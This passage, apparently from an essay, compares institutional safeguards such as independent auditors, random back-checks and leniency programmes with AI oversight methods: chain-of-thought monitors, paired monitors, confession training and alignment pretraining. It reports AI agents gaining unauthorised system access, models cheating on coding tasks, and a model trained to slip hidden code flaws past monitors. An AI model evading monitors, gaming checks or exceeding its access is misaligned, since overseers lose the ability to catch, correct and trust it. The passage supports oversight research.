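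More attempts can help at first and then do harm, as happened with the learned verifier that chose among candidate outputs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says this pattern is usually expected when a system optimises a proxy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that found the same pattern when models trained against a learned score. The experiment measured "true" performance with another reward model standing in for people, so it does not show where performance would peak for human judges. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that the extremal variant of Goodhart's law can set in sharply, often with little or no warning.

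Speed matters less if the overseer can adapt just as quickly. John and colleagues describe such a contest in pregnancy. The mother's body originally used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and over many generations they came to produce enormous amounts while mothers came to require more. In OpenAI's coding experiment, the agent adapted while the monitor applied the same rule throughout. Developers can retrain a monitor, but when they don't, decoupling is more likely than in an institution whose inspectors learn from each year's gaming.

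### What a model has already read

Campbell expected a measure to become less reliable as people used it more for decisions. A language model may learn how AI systems behave under oversight before anyone has scored it, because its pretraining text includes science fiction and technical papers about AI systems that cheat and scheme. New hospital managers also hear how others meet their targets, but nobody can choose everything they have read the way a developer can choose a model's training text.

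*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such text matters by training four versions of a model from scratch. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two also included artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly in one version and well in the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, such as one in which it designs its own successor. The table gives the share of bad choices.

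| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Further training in following instructions and behaving safely narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra examples of bad behaviour then behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

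The experiment used small models that chose between two written options, and it did not measure whether their reasoning was informative. It does show that text can change a model's behavior before any penalty does. Applying this to oversight is an inference, but stories about AI systems that deceive their monitors might make decoupling more likely, and accounts of systems that report honestly might make it less likely.

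If text did make a model's reasoning less informative, a promise not to penalise the reasoning would not prevent it. In answering the replies, John and colleagues distinguish "closed" failure, where pressure on a measure makes it worse, from "open" failure, where the measure is poor for some other reason. Relying less on the measure can help with closed failure, but with open failure it may only discard useful information.

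### Scandals and staged failures

Institutional case studies are a poor guide to how often measures fail, because people are more likely to write about a measure that fails than one that works. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 measures fail, and researchers write about half of the failures but only 2% of the successes. Readers will see 50 failures and 18 successes, a failure rate of 74%, when the true rate is 10%. Scott's critics raised a similar objection to his choice of examples.

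Some of the most memorable cases are poorly documented. John and colleagues describe a Soviet nail factory that ends up making a single immense nail, but they call the story apocryphal. Such stories can show how a measure might fail, but they are not good evidence that it did. Studies of whole populations are more useful for estimating how often such failures occur, and their results are less alarming. Jacob and Levitt estimated serious cheating in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms, and Kelman and Friedman found none of the predicted harms across England's hospital trusts.

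A related problem in AI research is that experimenters often cause the failure they want to study. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that people do not want, with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Early ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes. Herb Terrace then recorded every session with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. The paper finds similar weaknesses in scheming research, including missing control conditions and prompts that push models towards scheming, such as one experiment's instruction to achieve a goal "at all costs".

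A system may be able to do something without tending to do it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) keeps this distinction when it examines how well models can control their reasoning. It warns that greater control could make reasoning misleading, but says its experiments do not establish deliberate evasion.

Researchers have a good reason to cause misconduct, since they need examples to test a monitor on, but the result may depend on which examples they produce. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers rewarded models for cheating and tested monitors on hundreds of cases from impossible programming tasks. The monitors seemed to catch some models' cheating more often than others', but the catch rates were about the same on 70 tasks where every model had cheated. Most of the difference had come from which tasks each model cheated on. A catch rate from staged misconduct may therefore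 be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

Researchers no longer have to stage misconduct to study it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents from that year, including a multiday effort by OpenAI's internal agents to gain unauthorised access to computer systems at the company and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But the list, like a collection of institutional scandals, covers only cases where something went wrong. Misconduct also doesn't necessarily involve decoupling, since an agent can break into a computer system and describe every step in its reasoning. To find out how often readings decouple from behaviour, researchers would need to count misconduct in ordinary use without relying on those readings, and include models that have never caused an incident.

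## Which institutional safeguards carry over to AI oversight?

When people game a measure, institutions seldom drop it and are more likely to change who does the measuring, what depends on the result, or how they treat people who admit a failure. Economists have tested some of these safeguards on factories and village governments. The evidence for AI is patchier. Researchers have trained models under some of the safeguards, but others exist only as proposals or in laws that have not yet taken effect.

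### Auditors who don't depend on the company

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. Yet factories often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to collect the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors skipped some readings.

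Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Other factories reported paying about 24,000.
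- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported particulate levels above the legal limit at only 7% of these factories, but the back-checks found levels above it at 59%. The auditors had also reported 73% of the factories as just under the particulate limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the back-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

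The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly among the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. Acting on the measure improved conduct here because auditors no longer gained from falsifying it.

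Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot separate the effects of each. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business despite the back-checks. Randomly assigned auditors might still skip the measurements if they were paid too little, and well-paid auditors could take bribes if no one checked their work.

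Outside checks of AI developers still resemble Gujarat's old system in that the company being checked commissions the work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe developers commissioning outside groups to test particular capabilities and safeguards. They found little evidence that anyone gives similar assurance about a company's wider governance or about whether it follows its own safety framework.

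Illinois will require more under a law its governor signed in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of leading AI developers. It applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the audits start in January 2028. Auditors will examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

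The Illinois law bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires the auditor. Gujarat's rules on certification and rotation did not keep auditors honest while factories hired them, and the Illinois rules could fail for the same reason. An audit of legal compliance mainly checks whether the developer followed the rules, so it may also miss means–ends decoupling, where following the rules doesn't achieve their purpose.

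Other states are trying to regulate the auditors themselves. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California passed two laws in 2026, one to set standards for independent verifiers and one to create a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' summary, the register bill bars auditors from negotiating for jobs with companies they are auditing. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

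An investigator can depend on a company without being on its payroll. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR investigated using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. This isn't evidence that METR's findings were biased, but an investigator who needs that much free computing from the company under investigation is in a weaker position than a Gujarat auditor paid from a central fund.

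Alternatively, governments could do some of the auditing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared who does the auditing in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear security. They found that public bodies tend to be more involved where the risks are greater and a few companies dominate. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave most governance audits to private firms under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. However, they did not measure which arrangement works best.

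Back-checks should be easier with AI than with factories. A second auditor can rerun a test on the same saved copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions could change in the ten days or so before a back-check. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but if only two or three firms were qualified to audit AI, each would have good reason to please a developer it would probably audit again. No AI developer appears to have been audited under Gujarat's combination of safeguards, so its effect on AI audits is unknown.

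### Keeping consequences away from the measure

A measure is more likely to stay informative if nobody gains by improving it, which is why a low-stakes state test could show that Chicago's rising scores did not entirely reflect better learning. A milder safeguard is to give less weight to a measure that can be manipulated. For AI, the strict version would be never to use a monitor's reading of a model's reasoning or activations as a training signal. Researchers disagree about whether developers should go that far.

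The post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sets out both sides and quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument against doing so: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique" and argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the tools they use to inspect how the model reached it.

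The researcher Bronson Schoen gives a more practical reason: a developer needs at least one detector that it hasn't used in training. If training on outputs hides misconduct, the developer can look for it in the model's reasoning and then in its activations, but it has nowhere else to look once it has trained against the activations too.

Matt MacDermott gives a numerical example of the value of keeping a test out of training. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's ideas for training produce a well-behaved model. A test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of badly behaved ones, but a model can easily learn to pass it. Out of 100 models trained without the test, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones will pass. A developer that discards those that fail has a 50% chance of ending up with a good model. If it instead trains every model to pass, they all pass, and the chance stays at about 10%.

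Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research into training on model internals. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Whether to allow it depends on what the training does to the model, which experiments can establish. Nanda also points out that there are many ways to read a network. A developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one afterwards to check the result. Refitting the probe throughout training worries Nanda more, because the model might become hard to probe at all.

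Some critics would forbid much more than training on internals. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to penalising bad outputs, arguing that this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. A developer who stopped penalising bad outputs could hardly produce a useful model by current methods.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some detectors and keeping others for evaluation. It also suggests gentler responses to misconduct than a penalty. A developer could fix the flaw in the task, discard the attempt, or draw a general principle from the case and teach the model to reason about it. Discarding attempts does not always prevent cheating. In one experiment the paper cites, a model trained on another model's attempts still learned to cheat, even though researchers had removed the cheating from them.

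The leading developers mostly say that they do not optimise against their models' chain of thought. OpenAI and Google have policies against penalising it, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic has said that the judge used in the company's alignment training does not see it. According to Schoen, Anthropic originally did optimise against it.

These policies still allow some pressure on the chain of thought. In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, a copy of the model reasons with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and the model then learns to imitate that reasoning without the rules. This may do less harm than penalizing the chain of thought because it shapes the reasoning by example, but Schoen complains that OpenAI has not measured whether it does any harm. All three companies have also accidentally exposed reasoning to graders or penalties.

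This safeguard has the most direct support from AI experiments, because researchers have compared models trained with and without a penalty on their reasoning. The case for abstaining from this kind of training is stronger for written reasoning than for probes. A developer that makes one probe unreliable by training against it may be able to fit another, but a model has only one chain of thought, and people can read it without special tools.

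### Random checks and hidden measures

An overseer who cannot check everything has to decide how often to check and how much to reveal about the checks. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested more frequent checking in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before work began, nearly half the villages, chosen at random, learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

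Engineers estimated how much money went missing by comparing each road's likely cost with what officials said they had spent. They dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, checked local prices, and asked villagers what wages they had received. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which seldom proved theft. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some corruption may have shifted to a form that auditors were less likely to challenge.

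The experiment shows that more checking can reduce misconduct even where corruption is common, but that checking everything is not enough if the checks rarely produce proof. The same limit applies to a monitor that reads every chain of thought but can seldom establish from the text what the model did. Because these audits were announced in advance and certain to happen, the experiment cannot show whether surprise helps.

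Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on how much went missing overall. Less wage money went missing, perhaps because villagers had a personal interest in being paid, but the loss of materials did not change. Publishing an AI developer's audit report may similarly achieve little unless some readers have the expertise and a reason to examine it.

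Gujarat's back-checks are better evidence for random inspection, although they were only one part of a package of reforms. Auditors knew the odds of being checked and what the inspectors would measure. Only the timing was secret, which did not stop anyone from judging whether the standard was fair.

Hiding the measure itself has more serious drawbacks. A hospital that doesn't know what inspectors count can't game the count, but it also can't plan to improve it, and the public can't tell whether the inspectors are counting something worthwhile. Similar arguments have a long history in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a system's design can make it harder to attack. But the flaws are still there for someone to find, and designers who rely mainly on secrecy get a false sense of security. Publishing the design lets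 outsiders find flaws and other designers learn from them. Extending this reasoning to AI monitors is an inference, but it implies that an overseer should not depend on a monitor that works only while its method is secret.

Secrecy also protects a measure less from a model than from a manager, because training can adapt the model to any measure that affects its training score, even a secret one. Keeping a test out of that score therefore matters more than keeping it secret from the model. But published test questions can end up in a later model's training text. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what a test measures and how it is scored, keep the questions private, and let an outside auditor inspect them.

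Random checks are easy to apply to AI because a developer can read a random sample of its logs. Doing so would probably have revealed Anthropic's larger accidental exposure. Surprise tests are harder to apply because models recognise many tests. Olken varied how often outsiders inspected villages, but no published experiment appears to have done the same with AI developers.

### Do several measures fail together?

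A system that can fool one measure may also fool several, contrary to what overseers often hope. The Gujarat audits covered a range of pollutants, and under the old system false readings were common for both water (27%) and air (31%). Measuring more pollutants gave little protection because the same auditor reported them all. The back-checks revealed the problem because different people took those readings.

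For two AI monitors, the benefit depends on how often they miss the same misconduct. Suppose each misses a share *m* of cases, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. Then

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If two monitors each miss 20% of misconduct and their misses are unrelated, only 4% gets past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% does. At a correlation of 1, the figure is 20%, and the second monitor adds expense but catches nothing more. A second monitor can also add false alarms, since two monitors that each wrongly flag 2% of honest work may flag up to 4% between them.

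These figures hold only while the model's behaviour stays the same. If a developer trains a model against both monitors, only misconduct that both miss still earns a reward. Such misconduct might have been 4% of cases at first, but training can make it more common.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that a model may have difficulty learning to use its reasoning to get past two monitors at once if one of them reads that reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code and rewarded it for getting them past a monitor. With a single monitor, whether it saw only the code or the reasoning as well, the model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often. With both monitors at once, it could not use its reasoning to improve without alerting the one that read it.

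The result is encouraging because the researchers tried to produce evasion and failed. But Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, and newer ones depend less on written reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show that any two monitors would do as well. Two copies of one model with different instructions will probably share many blind spots, and a monitor from the same family as the agent may share the agent's. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had this weakness, since it used a model from the same family as one that took part. A developer can estimate the overlap by testing its monitors on known misconduct and comparing the cases each misses. It should repeat the comparison after training.

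### Rewarding an honest admission

Some regulators get information by being lenient with offenders who come forward. Since 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it to the US Justice Department has been able to escape prosecution if it meets certain conditions. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) estimates from 20 years of American cases that leniency reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which the authorities detected them by 62%. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so both figures depend on Miller's model of how cartels behave.

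In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related approach. They had GPT-5 Thinking answer a request and then write a separate "confession" about how fully it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A grader scored the confession only for honesty. This score did not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated lost no reward by admitting it.

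The researchers then tested the model in situations that differed from its training and were designed to reveal invented facts, ignored instructions, cheating and scheming. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. Whether that is a good result depends on how often the model misbehaved overall. It would have confessed to 89% of its misconduct if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, but to only 56% if it misbehaved in 10%. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly, so much of the result came from the model's existing tendency to admit faults.

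The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This is plausible for blatant misconduct, because describing what happened takes less work than inventing a consistent false account that will convince the grader. The assumption is less certain for subtle misconduct that the grader can't verify, where training might favour confessions that only sound honest. A model also can't confess to an error it hasn't detected.

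The comparison with cartels is loose. Leniency works on cartels largely because each member fears being punished if another confesses first. A single model has no accomplice who might confess first, and confession training does not lower the reward for a model's answer when the model keeps quiet about misconduct. Confession training is therefore better suited to finding misconduct than to deterring it.

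If a confession lowered the reward for the answer it described, the model would lose the protection that made confessing safe, and training could begin to discourage confession. A developer that finds misconduct through a confession may still be tempted to penalise it, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* includes confession-based monitors among the detectors that developers could train against.
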